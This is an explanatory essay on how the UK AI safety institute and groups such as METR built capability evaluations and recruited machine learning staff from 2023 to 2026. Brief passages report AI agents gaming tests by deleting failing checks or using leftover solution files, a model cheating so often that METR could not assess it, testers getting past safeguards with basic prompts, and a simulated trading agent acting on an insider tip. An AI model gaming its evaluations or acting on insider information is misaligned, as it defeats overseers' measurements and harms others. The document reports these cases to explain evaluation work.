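# How AI safety institutes and independent evaluators recruited machine learning engineers after 2023

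## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and who can build one

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks from them. Britain and the United States each founded one in 2023, and a few independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, do similar work. All of them needed staff who could run experiments on large AI models, but most people with that skill already worked at AI companies or universities. The British government began in June 2023 with a temporary Taskforce. The AI Safety Institute succeeded it that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

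Much of the work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea a month before the Taskforce began. It listed nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. It distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine what a model is inclined to do. Its rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for a malicious user to cause extreme harm, however well the model behaves in ordinary use.

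*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts probe the model by hand), and uplift trials, which compare people using the model with people using only other tools, such as a search engine. Automated tests need the most machine learning engineering, so they matter most in determining who can do this work.

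### How evaluators make one

An evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of actor could bring about a particular harm. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, told Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that evaluators next ask what activities the harm would involve, then turn each activity into a task that a computer can run repeatedly. Each stage leaves something out, since nobody can let a model commit real crimes to see whether it can. The choice of actor also shapes the test. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should be ones that an inexperienced person would write, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking them from recordings of such people using a model.

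As a harmless example, suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent (a model that acts in steps, using tools) can maintain software without help. The agent's task is to repair a small software project in which someone has planted a fault. The agent succeeds if the repaired project passes checks that the agent cannot see.

Barnes's account suggests that writing such a task is usually hard. In her experience, datasets are broken by default, often in stupid ways. A task may work on a researcher's laptop but be impossible in a data centre because a website blocks the agent as a bot. A research engineer from the AI company Anthropic scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. If a model had done the same, an evaluator might have concluded that it lacked the ability.

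The agent will run code that nobody has checked, so engineers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps it from affecting other systems. Small errors in setting up the sandbox can be serious. OpenAI reported that a misconfigured environment at Irregular, one of its outside testers, let models reach the public internet during exercises that were meant to be offline.

The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it act. In the example, the model issues a command to open a file, change a line or run the project, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or uses up its budget.

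The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Suppose the agent does badly at first, and evaluators find from the transcripts that it keeps giving up because the scaffold cuts off slow commands after ten seconds. Allowing two minutes might triple its successes without any change to the model. Other methods include rewording the prompt, giving the agent more computing power, training the model further on similar tasks and bypassing the safeguards that make it refuse. Evaluators never know that they have finished. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

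Elicitation can also overstate an agent's ability. If engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the agent repairs one project, they have fitted the prompt to that project. They should therefore tune the prompt on other broken projects and keep the one they will report on for the final test. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, describes failing to separate the two as one of the most common and damaging mistakes. As a starting point, the network suggests using a handful of items for exploration and splitting the rest, with 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end.

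The project in the example either passes the hidden checks or fails them, but the result can be misleading. An agent may find the checks and delete the ones it fails, or come across a solution file that somebody left in the sandbox. To catch this, someone has to read the transcripts or build another model to scan them. Fortune (2026) reported that METR could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. Prose answers are even harder to score. Domain experts write a marking scheme, a language model applies it, and people check a sample of its marks.

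### What 12 successes in 40 runs can support

If the agent repairs the project in 12 of 40 runs, its success rate is 30%, but a different 40 runs would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For pass-or-fail scores, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of runs. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, and a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%. Halving the standard error would take 160 runs. That is cheap for a small repair job but very expensive for the most realistic tasks, which by Barnes's estimate might each last weeks and use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing.

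The 7-point standard error applies only to this one project. Suppose the 40 runs had instead covered ten projects, four runs each, and the agent had repaired three of them every time and the other seven never. The total would still be 12 of 40, but the repeat runs would add no information about software repair in general. There would in effect be ten observations, and the standard error would double to about 14 points. Miller found that accounting for related items more than tripled the standard error on some real benchmarks. Ignoring this affects comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

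A 30% success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. If eight professional developers try the repair under the same time limit and six succeed, the gap between 75% and 30% is 45 points with a standard error of about 17, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few people. The evaluator still has to decide whether the developers may use the internet, how to pay them so that they try hard, and how expert they should be. Tests designed for people also tend to work badly for models. Barnes gives the example of the medical exam, which is a fair guide to how good a doctor a person will be but a much worse guide for a model.

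An evaluation ends with a written report of the evaluators' judgement. In the example, they might conclude that, with this scaffold and budget, the agent repairs this project about three times in ten, well short of professional developers, and that better elicitation could raise the figure. The UK institute drafts much of the report before it gets access to the model, including its methods and the sort of claims it expects to make, because there is little time afterwards. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release, so far mostly with access that the developer grants voluntarily. For this testing, the institute allowed one to two weeks for a light automated round with checking and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest tests. It also thought the science was too immature for an outside evaluator to certify any model as safe.

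### Who does which part

The steps call on different trades, though in a small team one person may cover several.

| Step | Who mainly does it | What tends to go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Subject specialist, such as a virologist or security expert | The test measures an ability with no link to the harm |
| Tasks | Subject specialist with a software engineer | Tasks are impossible, ambiguous or too easy |
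| Isolated environment | Software engineer | The agent gets out, or finds the answers |
| Scaffold and elicitation | Machine learning engineer | A capable model looks weak |
| Scoring | Software engineer, with a specialist for marking schemes | Cheating counts as success |
| Error estimates and human baseline | Statistician, with skilled people to attempt the tasks | Readers take noise for a finding |
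| Written judgement | Research scientist with a subject specialist | The claims outrun the evidence |

Engineering makes up a large share of these rows, and probably a larger share of the hours. The AI Security Institute's *Cybersecurity Engineer* advert, from spring 2026, allots 60% of the job to designing and developing evaluations (including scaffolds), 30% to infrastructure, and 10% to research and communication. These figures are only a rough guide, because they describe one post in one team and the 60% combines design with building. The institute also says in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that it spent two years on the technical systems behind its tests, including Inspect, its free software library for writing and scoring evaluations. It also needed places to run untrusted code, a way to track and audit calls to the companies' models, and enough computing to host large models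 itself. The institute says that most of this goes undocumented and that every team attempting serious evaluation builds it from scratch.

Subject specialists are fewer but harder to replace. Barnes found that the scarcer the expertise a task needed, the harder the task was to make, because METR could not simply hire contractors to build it and try it out. The UK institute's *Engineering Lead* advert describes a chemical and biological team that combines machine learning researchers and software engineers with virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists.

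Employers further divide the machine learning staff into research scientists and research engineers. In the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up. They need hands-on research experience with language models and the ability to find flaws in a safety claim. Engineers build the systems that let experiments run quickly and at scale. They need production-quality Python and experience of supporting a research team. Another advert, *Misuse Red Team*, makes scientists responsible for the conclusions and engineers responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility. The institute hires along the whole range between the two roles and lets people alternate. By 2026 it also expected both to be able to direct AI agents and check their work, so AI had begun to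 take over some of the engineering.

### Mobilization or standing capacity

Governments have quickly moved scientists onto urgent problems in wars and pandemics. The hiring that began in 2023 is the nearest thing to a trial of whether they could do the same with ordinary machine learning researchers if AI risk became urgent. The alternative to this kind of mobilization is standing capacity, a trained team with tools and access that exists before anyone urgently needs it.

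The job requirements give some support to mobilization. In an early advert, when its technical team numbered about 12, METR sought people with a strong machine learning publication record or several years of hard engineering or research in the field. It did not list previous work on AI safety as a requirement. The UK institute's cybersecurity post required Python, experience of attacking or testing computer systems, and a strong interest in making AI safer. Adverts show what employers hoped would be enough, but not how the recruits turned out.

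Other parts of the job look much harder to improvise, because a researcher who changes jobs in an emergency does not bring along the necessary tools or access to models. A newcomer can learn to write a scaffold in weeks, but the tools behind it took the UK institute two years to build. Access requires agreement with the companies. To find a model's limits, the institute wants a version that does not refuse harmful requests, permission to train it further, and regular discussions with the staff who built it.

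It is less clear how much specialised knowledge there was to learn in advance. As late as January 2026, consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute's parent agency. Recruits in 2023 therefore had no manual to work from, but neither did anyone else, which must have narrowed the advantage of the few people who had started earlier.

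Whether a mobilization worked depends on which of at least four possible goals it was meant to achieve. The easiest to measure is the number of people hired, but that shows little beyond the fact that the salaries and the cause were attractive enough.

Working tests are a better measure of an evaluation team than staff numbers, because a team can have plenty of staff and few tests that survive scrutiny, or the reverse. In 2024 Barnes said that METR was badly short of machine learning researchers and engineers to build its tasks, but by then it had already tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

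Barnes was blunt about how little influence METR had on companies' decisions. It worked under confidentiality agreements, needed the companies' permission to publish, and had "no power to tell them what to do". Evidence of influence would be a company delaying a release or changing a safeguard because of what an outside team found.

New safety methods are the most demanding of the four. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but it doesn't make the model any less dangerous. That takes stronger safeguards or progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some skills carry over, since both kinds of work involve running careful experiments on large models. But an evaluation starts from a harm that someone has already described, while an alignment researcher often has to work out what to measure. Shevlane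 and colleagues expected even testing for alignment to be the hardest part of their programme, because it would require confidence about how a model behaves in situations that no tester had thought to set up.

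## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce, June 2023 to January 2024

The British Taskforce started with broader and more commercial aims than testing models. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, launched it in April 2023 with £100 million to help Britain build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would pay for computing infrastructure and AI in public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. The plan included safety mainly as a way to earn the trust of businesses and the public.

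On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, as the Taskforce's chair. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, also shifted the emphasis by making safety research a key focus in the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain would host later that year. Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers promised him the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines.

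Hogarth went further on Twitter, telling potential recruits that he had £100 million to spend on AI safety. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement from September, still listed the older aims of using AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability among the Taskforce's jobs. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that those two jobs went back to the wider department in November. In practice, though, researchers who joined from June onwards were joining a safety project. That probably made them easier to hire, since a programme to buy AI for public services had little to offer a safety researcher.

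The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which employed about 1,500 civil servants. In its first progress report, published on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that when Hogarth arrived, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher (someone who works on the most advanced models). This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. His job was to advise the Secretary of State on AI policy (AI Safety Institute, 2024), so the department apparently had nobody whose main work was running experiments on models.

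### Two teams under ordinary rules

Hogarth needed civil servants as well as researchers, and he credited the two groups about equally. Sunak released Ollie Ilott from Downing Street to lead the civil servants. Ilott had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team during the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth admired what he called Ilott's "General Groves" energy, after the general who ran the Manhattan Project, and admitted that he was still learning to speak "civil service" himself.

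The Taskforce's promised delegated authority was more limited than the term might suggest. The first progress report described the Taskforce as a start-up that followed the same rules as the rest of government. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, remained personally answerable for the money, and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied. Ministers answered to Parliament for what the Taskforce did. Recruits had to satisfy the department's conflict-of-interest policy. After they left, the standard rules on outside jobs for former officials applied to them, which could matter a good deal to someone hoping to return to an AI company.

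Conflicts of interest were the most awkward of these, because people who understood frontier AI tended to have money or friends in it. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, argued to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December that anyone with no conflicts at all would have nothing to do with AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, said she had gone through every line of Hogarth's investments with him. Hogarth, who took no salary, agreed to sell those that fell within the Taskforce's scope at their value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from what he learned in the job. The department then applied a scaled-down version of this process to other members, and set up a team to run the checks so that they would not delay hiring.

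The committee was not entirely satisfied. Munby said the department would not publish more about its leaders' interests than it normally did for officials. Rebecca Long Bailey, an MP on the committee, replied that members would just have to take Munby's word for it.

The Taskforce seems to have moved quickly without any exemption from the rules. It had a chair with access to the Prime Minister, a director who knew how Whitehall worked, and officials who gave priority to one slow procedure.

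### How the Taskforce recruited

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report, published on 30 October, that persuading leading researchers to work for the government was the hardest part. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen sharply, and the best-known AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from colleagues. Hogarth's answer was "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." He offered researchers a place in the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

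Officials thought this worked. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, told MPs on 8 November that they had worried about attracting the right people but had been pleasantly surprised by the quality of those who came (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He attributed this to researchers' belief that the industry should not assess itself. Mian had an incentive to sound positive, and he gave no figures for how many people had turned the Taskforce down. Still, some of the hires are hard to explain by pay, such as Jade Leung, who joined in October and had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI.

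The mission appealed most to people who already shared it, and Hogarth reached them largely through personal networks. He also used Twitter to call for AI specialists and safety researchers from anywhere in the world. Someone unconnected to the Taskforce reposted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, with a link to the online form. Hogarth and Rajkumar were interviewing by July. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, Hogarth wrote that researchers he had never met had been urging their friends to join.

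The first recruits' previous employers named in the September report were two companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and three safety research groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Redwood and the Center for AI Safety were also outside partners of the Taskforce. This suggests that the Taskforce drew heavily on a small community that was already worried about AI, which is easier than persuading machine learning engineers who had given little thought to its risks.

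Hogarth kept the commitment small for senior academics. Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and alignment, agreed to help plan the research programme before the summit. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a large public test of generative AI models that summer, joined in October to work on social harms and safety infrastructure while running her own organisation, Humane Intelligence. Two people from another partner came on secondment. Such arrangements let a new team benefit quickly from its recruits' reputations, though the recruits worked fewer hours.

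Hogarth also promised researchers the resources they would have had at a leading company. Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the House of Lords in September that three such companies, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, had committed to giving "deep access" to their models. In November, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told the committee that the access agreements were very complex and that officials were still negotiating them. The government had not asked for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for the moment was getting access in the form that the public would have. But it had secured a guarantee that companies would not log its prompts for use in later models.

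The Taskforce could use computing infrastructure arranged with Downing Street's data science team, but the large public supercomputer it helped to launch, Isambard-AI in Bristol, did not yet exist. In December, Donelan expected it the following summer. Early recruits therefore had to join before it was available and trust that it would come.

The summit, set for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, gave the recruiting drive a deadline. In September, Hogarth urged people to apply at once because the summit was eight weeks away. It also gave academics a natural point at which to leave, ministers a reason to clear obstacles, and researchers an audience of governments and company heads. Mian called the summit an important test for the team. But someone who joined in September had less than two months to produce something for it, too little time for most of the slow work of building evaluations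 described in the previous section.

### What the team showed at Bletchley Park

The team prepared the ten-minute demonstrations that opened the summit's roundtable discussions. The demonstrations covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress in AI. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described the work three months later in an account of its approach to evaluations.

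To study misuse, the in-house researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. With 101 questions, the standard error on the later figure is roughly 5 percentage points, so sampling noise cannot explain a rise of 55 points. The implications for safety are much less clear, because the questions measured knowledge, and making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. The institute classed question sets of this kind as broad but shallow, useful mainly for deciding where to look more closely.

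Other parts of the misuse work tested something closer to a real threat but used weaker methods. Cybersecurity specialists from an outside firm divided an attack into separate tasks and scored how well language models did each one against expert performance. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. But the scores rested on the specialists' judgement, and nobody measured how novices did without a model, so the exercise could not show how much a model helped. In a comparison with web search, the models mostly gave about the same information. They sometimes coached users through a problem in a way that search could not, but they were also wrong often enough to set a novice back. The clearest finding was that testers could get past one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

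The most carefully controlled experiment was about social class. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career. They then changed only the parents' occupations or the teenager's sex. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. Nothing else in the profile changed, so the parents' background is the obvious explanation. The published example covers a single profile, so it does not establish how large the bias is in general.

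The team relied mostly on partners, including METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, for its work on loss of control. Apollo's demonstration showed a simulated trading agent acting on an insider tip.

Officials later disagreed about how to describe this work. In December Donelan told MPs that the team could give the demonstrations because it had already evaluated some existing models. In February the institute wrote that the purpose of the demonstrations "was not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field. Mian had already told the committee that much of the work had not been peer reviewed.

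Both descriptions are partly right. The microbiology questions and the career advice experiment were evaluations in the ordinary sense, though small. Researchers gave models a fixed set of inputs and counted the results. Only the microbiology questions had much to do with dangerous capabilities. The programme as a whole was a set of illustrations, and none of it was pre-deployment testing, because the next generation of models was not ready. That seems a reasonable result for a team whose research side was a few months old, but it is weak evidence that the Taskforce could yet find the limits of a new model.

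The demonstrations may have had more effect as persuasion. In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) credited the evidence presented around the summit with leading nine AI companies to agree to let governments test their next models before and after release, and with leading the government to make the Taskforce permanent. The demonstrations can hardly have caused the government's decision, since Sunak had announced the new institute on 26 October, the week before anyone at the summit saw them. They may have helped secure the companies' agreement, although Clifford reminded MPs that it was not binding and that companies could withdraw.

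### After the deadline

On 2 November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a change that put it on a permanent footing, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Mian told MPs that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding to the end of the decade. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with governments, companies and the public.

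Two of the best-known recruits soon left. By 5 February 2024, Krueger had returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months. This was close to the original plan, since the Taskforce had announced that he would help until the summit. Chowdhury's departure looks less planned. The Taskforce had presented her as a major appointment on 30 October, and 14 weeks later Hogarth wrote that they would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could focus on her other projects. Hogarth said the team had consolidated around a core plan for research and engineering in the months after the summit.

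Their replacements were at least as senior. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts. Geoffrey Irving, who had led alignment teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became a research director alongside him and Gal. In July, a potential recruit had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people, but that he doubted they would ever get someone like Irving. Hogarth took the appointment as proof of how far they had come. It may also reflect the institute's greater permanence. By the time the institute announced Irving, it had secured long-term funding, hired several respected researchers and begun testing companies' models before release, none of which it had done by July.

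### From three years of experience to 168

Hogarth promised to judge the Taskforce by a single number, the total years of frontier AI experience on its research team. In February 2024 he called this number the "core KPI" (key performance indicator). The total started with Rajkumar's three years, passed 50 after 11 weeks, reached 150 after 18 weeks, and was 168 in January 2024.

| Date | Total years of experience | Researchers | Average years each |
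|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 | Not given | – |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | Not given | – |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 | 7.3 |

Measuring the team by its combined years of experience made sense. Hogarth could have raised a plain headcount by hiring recent graduates, but the department lacked people who had worked on large models and could judge a company's claims about them. Publishing the figure regularly also showed when growth slowed. The team added about 4 years of experience a week up to early September, about 14 a week over the next seven weeks, and fewer than 2 a week between the summit and the end of January. In September Hogarth said he planned to grow the team by another factor of ten, without giving a date. By February his target was 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, a little over double the 23 he had.

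It is unclear whose years went into the total. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in a parliamentary answer that the Taskforce had 14 researchers. The answer is undated, but it uses the name that the Taskforce adopted on 7 September. Its question number is also lower than that of a question tabled on 20 October, which Scully (2023) answered on 26 October in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*. The undated answer therefore probably dates from between early September and late October.

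The experience total tripled over those weeks, so the average per researcher depends heavily on the date of the headcount. If there were 14 researchers in early September, they averaged a little under 4 years each, which is plausible for a young team in a young field. If there were still 14 at the end of October, the average was nearly 11 years. For comparison, Hogarth considered Irving one of the world's leading AI safety researchers and gave his entire career in machine learning as 8 years.

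The earlier date doesn't fully solve the problem. If the team grew from 14 people in September to 23 by the end of October, its size in February, the nine newcomers would have needed about 100 years of experience between them, or 11 each, which is again more than Irving had. The October team could have been larger than February's, since some people left in between. Otherwise, the total most likely used a broader definition than the headcount did. It may have included part-time academics and secondees, or counted all of a professor's years in machine learning as frontier experience. None of the three progress reports defines the measure, so it is impossible to tell.

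Even with a clear definition, the measure would not have accounted for the Taskforce's mix of part-time and full-time staff. Suppose a professor with 12 years in the field works there one day a week, while an engineer with two years' experience works there full time. The professor adds six times as much to the total but does a fifth as much work. The measure also reflects only the net effect of arrivals and departures. The rise from 150 to 168 could have come from a few junior hires and no losses, or from several senior people joining while others of similar standing left. Given what happened to Krueger and Chowdhury, the second explanation is at least partly true.

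The Taskforce's main measure of progress also left out some of the people it needed to hire. Much evaluation work is engineering, and in October the Taskforce was advertising for engineers. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that one post required excellent knowledge of training, prompting or evaluating current models. The other, for a senior software engineer who would also make tools for the researchers, required substantial experience of building scalable, private and secure systems. On a strict reading of the measure, a very good software engineer with 15 years' experience could have added nothing to it. In February 2024 the institute was still looking for a head of engineering.

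## The UK institute from 2024 to 2026

The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, gave the number of technical researchers as more than 30, up from 23 in February, but left out their total years of experience. By November 2026 the institute's *About* page put its technical staff at more than 100. In between, the institute tested more than 30 models and published a good deal of research, but in September 2026 it lost early access to at least one important new model.

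### The target for the end of 2024

It is unclear whether the institute reached Hogarth's target of 50 to 60 technical researchers, because the May report was the last in the series that gave the counts. Earlier and later figures suggest that it came close. The team grew by about one person every two weeks between February and May 2024, and at about the same average rate from then until November 2026. At that rate it would have had about 47 people at the end of 2024, and a modest rise in hiring that autumn would have brought it to 50. The institute was still recruiting at that point. In *Why I joined AISI*, an essay from October 2024, Irving invited scientists and engineers to apply to all its technical teams.

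The 2026 figure may not be directly comparable with the 2024 one, because the institute counted "technical researchers" in 2024 and "technical staff", possibly a broader group, in 2026. A New York Times article from May 2026, republished in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put the entire workforce at roughly 100. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical headcount for the total, since the institute lists policy, operations and strategy teams in addition to its 100 technical staff.

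In February 2024, Saqib Bhatti told Parliament on the government's behalf that the institute and the department's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials. He did not give separate figures for the two.

As the team grew, its work spread beyond evaluations. When Irving started in April 2024, most of the technical work was testing models for dangerous capabilities and checking how well their safeguards held up. He soon helped start a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The institute later split that team into several. By 2026 it also had researchers working on alignment, on ways to control models that might be misaligned, and on how AI influences people.

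The institute continued its work on loss of control after it was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State, told Parliament that the government still had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

### Pay inside the civil service

The institute says its funding is £66 million a year. The Taskforce's original £100 million averaged £50 million a year, so the budget has grown, though much more slowly than the technical team. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million.

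Paying individual engineers well was harder, because they are civil servants. The institute's solution is a "technical talent allowance", which it adds to a civil service base salary. The allowance is part of ordinary pay and staff can spend it as they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. In a job advert that closed in June 2026, the AI Security Institute gave these bands:

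| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 |

The allowance makes up between 43% and 53% of the total. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so they differ in pay only because of the allowance. The base salaries presumably follow ordinary civil service grades, so the allowance would let the institute pay a specialist far more than other officials of the same rank. The institute also placed the job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data work, saying the role needed deep expertise in frontier AI safety.

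Staff receive smaller pension contributions because so much of their pay is an allowance. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to their pensions and nothing on the allowance. At Level 7, the contribution is about £20,700, or 14% of total pay.

Few applicants should expect the top figure. The June 2026 job was on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. The institute expected to appoint at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate, with a salary of £85,000 to £115,000. The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty".

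Civil service rules probably limit pay more than a shortage of money does. A hundred people at Level 7, with their pension contributions, would cost about £16.6 million, a quarter of the annual budget. That excludes payroll taxes, support staff and the salaries of senior leaders, who can earn more than £145,000, but many technical staff must be on lower levels. The institute could probably have afforded to pay more, at least to a few people it badly wanted, if the rules had allowed it. Higher pay might not have persuaded many more people to join, since even double the top salary would be a small fraction of a multimillion-dollar package.

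Hogarth sold investments to take up the post, including a stake in Anthropic. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might have been worth $900 billion by mid-2026. He told the New York Times that the choice had been expensive, but right.

### Selection, visas and vetting

Candidates for technical jobs send a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. For the June 2026 job, the institute planned separate interviews about research and about behaviour at work. This process is much closer to how an AI company hires than to the usual civil service method, in which candidates describe past experience in a set format. The institute has dropped that format even for its non-technical jobs.

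The institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. Candidates for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in Britain. The exemption matters because so much of the field is American. Xander Davies, an American who was 25 in May 2026, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. After studying at Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

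Security vetting is less flexible. All recruits need a criminal record check and baseline clearance, and the institute strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorism check. That check and the next level up usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, while the highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten.

An engineer from California can therefore get the job and the visa but may have to wait two years for the clearance. Not every job needs clearance, and someone who builds software for evaluations may be able to work without it. But the institute works closely with the intelligence and security agencies, so a newcomer without clearance who finds something alarming may be unable to attend the meeting where officials discuss it.

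The institute tried to reach American talent more directly by opening an office in San Francisco. Hogarth announced the plan in May 2024, saying that the office would help the institute work with its US counterpart and recruit on both sides of the Atlantic, and that jobs there would follow soon. In November 2026 the institute let applicants choose between London and six other British cities, and did not mention San Francisco. The office seems not to have become a lasting route into the institute, though some people may have joined through it. It would have spared recruits a move across the Atlantic, but it could not have solved the vetting problem, because they would not have built up British residence while working there.

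### Friction and earned freedom

In an interview for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the institute, said pay was one problem in hiring specialists into government. He said rigid promotion structures also frustrated people, and long vetting procedures kept experts who were new to Britain from sharing what they knew in classified settings.

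Wallich also thought that some well-intentioned practices, such as hiding candidates' names and assessing everyone in the same way, made specialists harder to find. This is plausible in a field as small as AI safety, where the best evidence about a researcher is often published work that anyone on the panel would recognise. Coding tests help in assessing engineers, whose skill shows in the result, but they are probably less useful for judging whether a scientist picks good questions.

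Wallich still thought the institute had shown that a public mission could attract strong technical people. He credited recruitment flexibilities, including a pilot of "Class Approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping the usual standards for interviews and oversight. The name suggests that officials approved a whole category of jobs at once rather than each appointment separately.

Irving, who had become the institute's chief scientist, was more positive. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, he said that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen. He thought that when a team uses its freedom to produce results, "people tend to give you further freedoms."

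The two accounts are compatible. Irving wrote as a senior leader who was also trying to recruit his own successor, and someone who enters near the top has little reason to notice a slow promotion system. He also said only that friction had fallen, so Wallich's complaints could still be accurate. The improvements and the remaining problems may also have had different causes. A department can agree to quicker approvals for a team that has impressed it, but vetting rules cover the whole government, and one team's good research on language models is little reason to change them.

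If Irving is right, a new emergency team should expect the most friction at the start, when it most needs to move quickly and has no results to show. The 2023 Taskforce largely avoided this because it had the Prime Minister's backing in place of a track record.

### What the team published

The institute dates most of its main outputs on the AI Security Institute's *Blog*.

| Date | Output |
|---|---|
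| By 5 February 2024 | First testing of models before release |
| 21 April 2024 | Inspect, released as free software |
| 20 May 2024 | First technical results, from tests of public models |
| 19 November 2024 | First published pre-deployment evaluation, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 18 December 2024 | Pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 |
| 18 December 2025 | First *Frontier AI Trends Report* |

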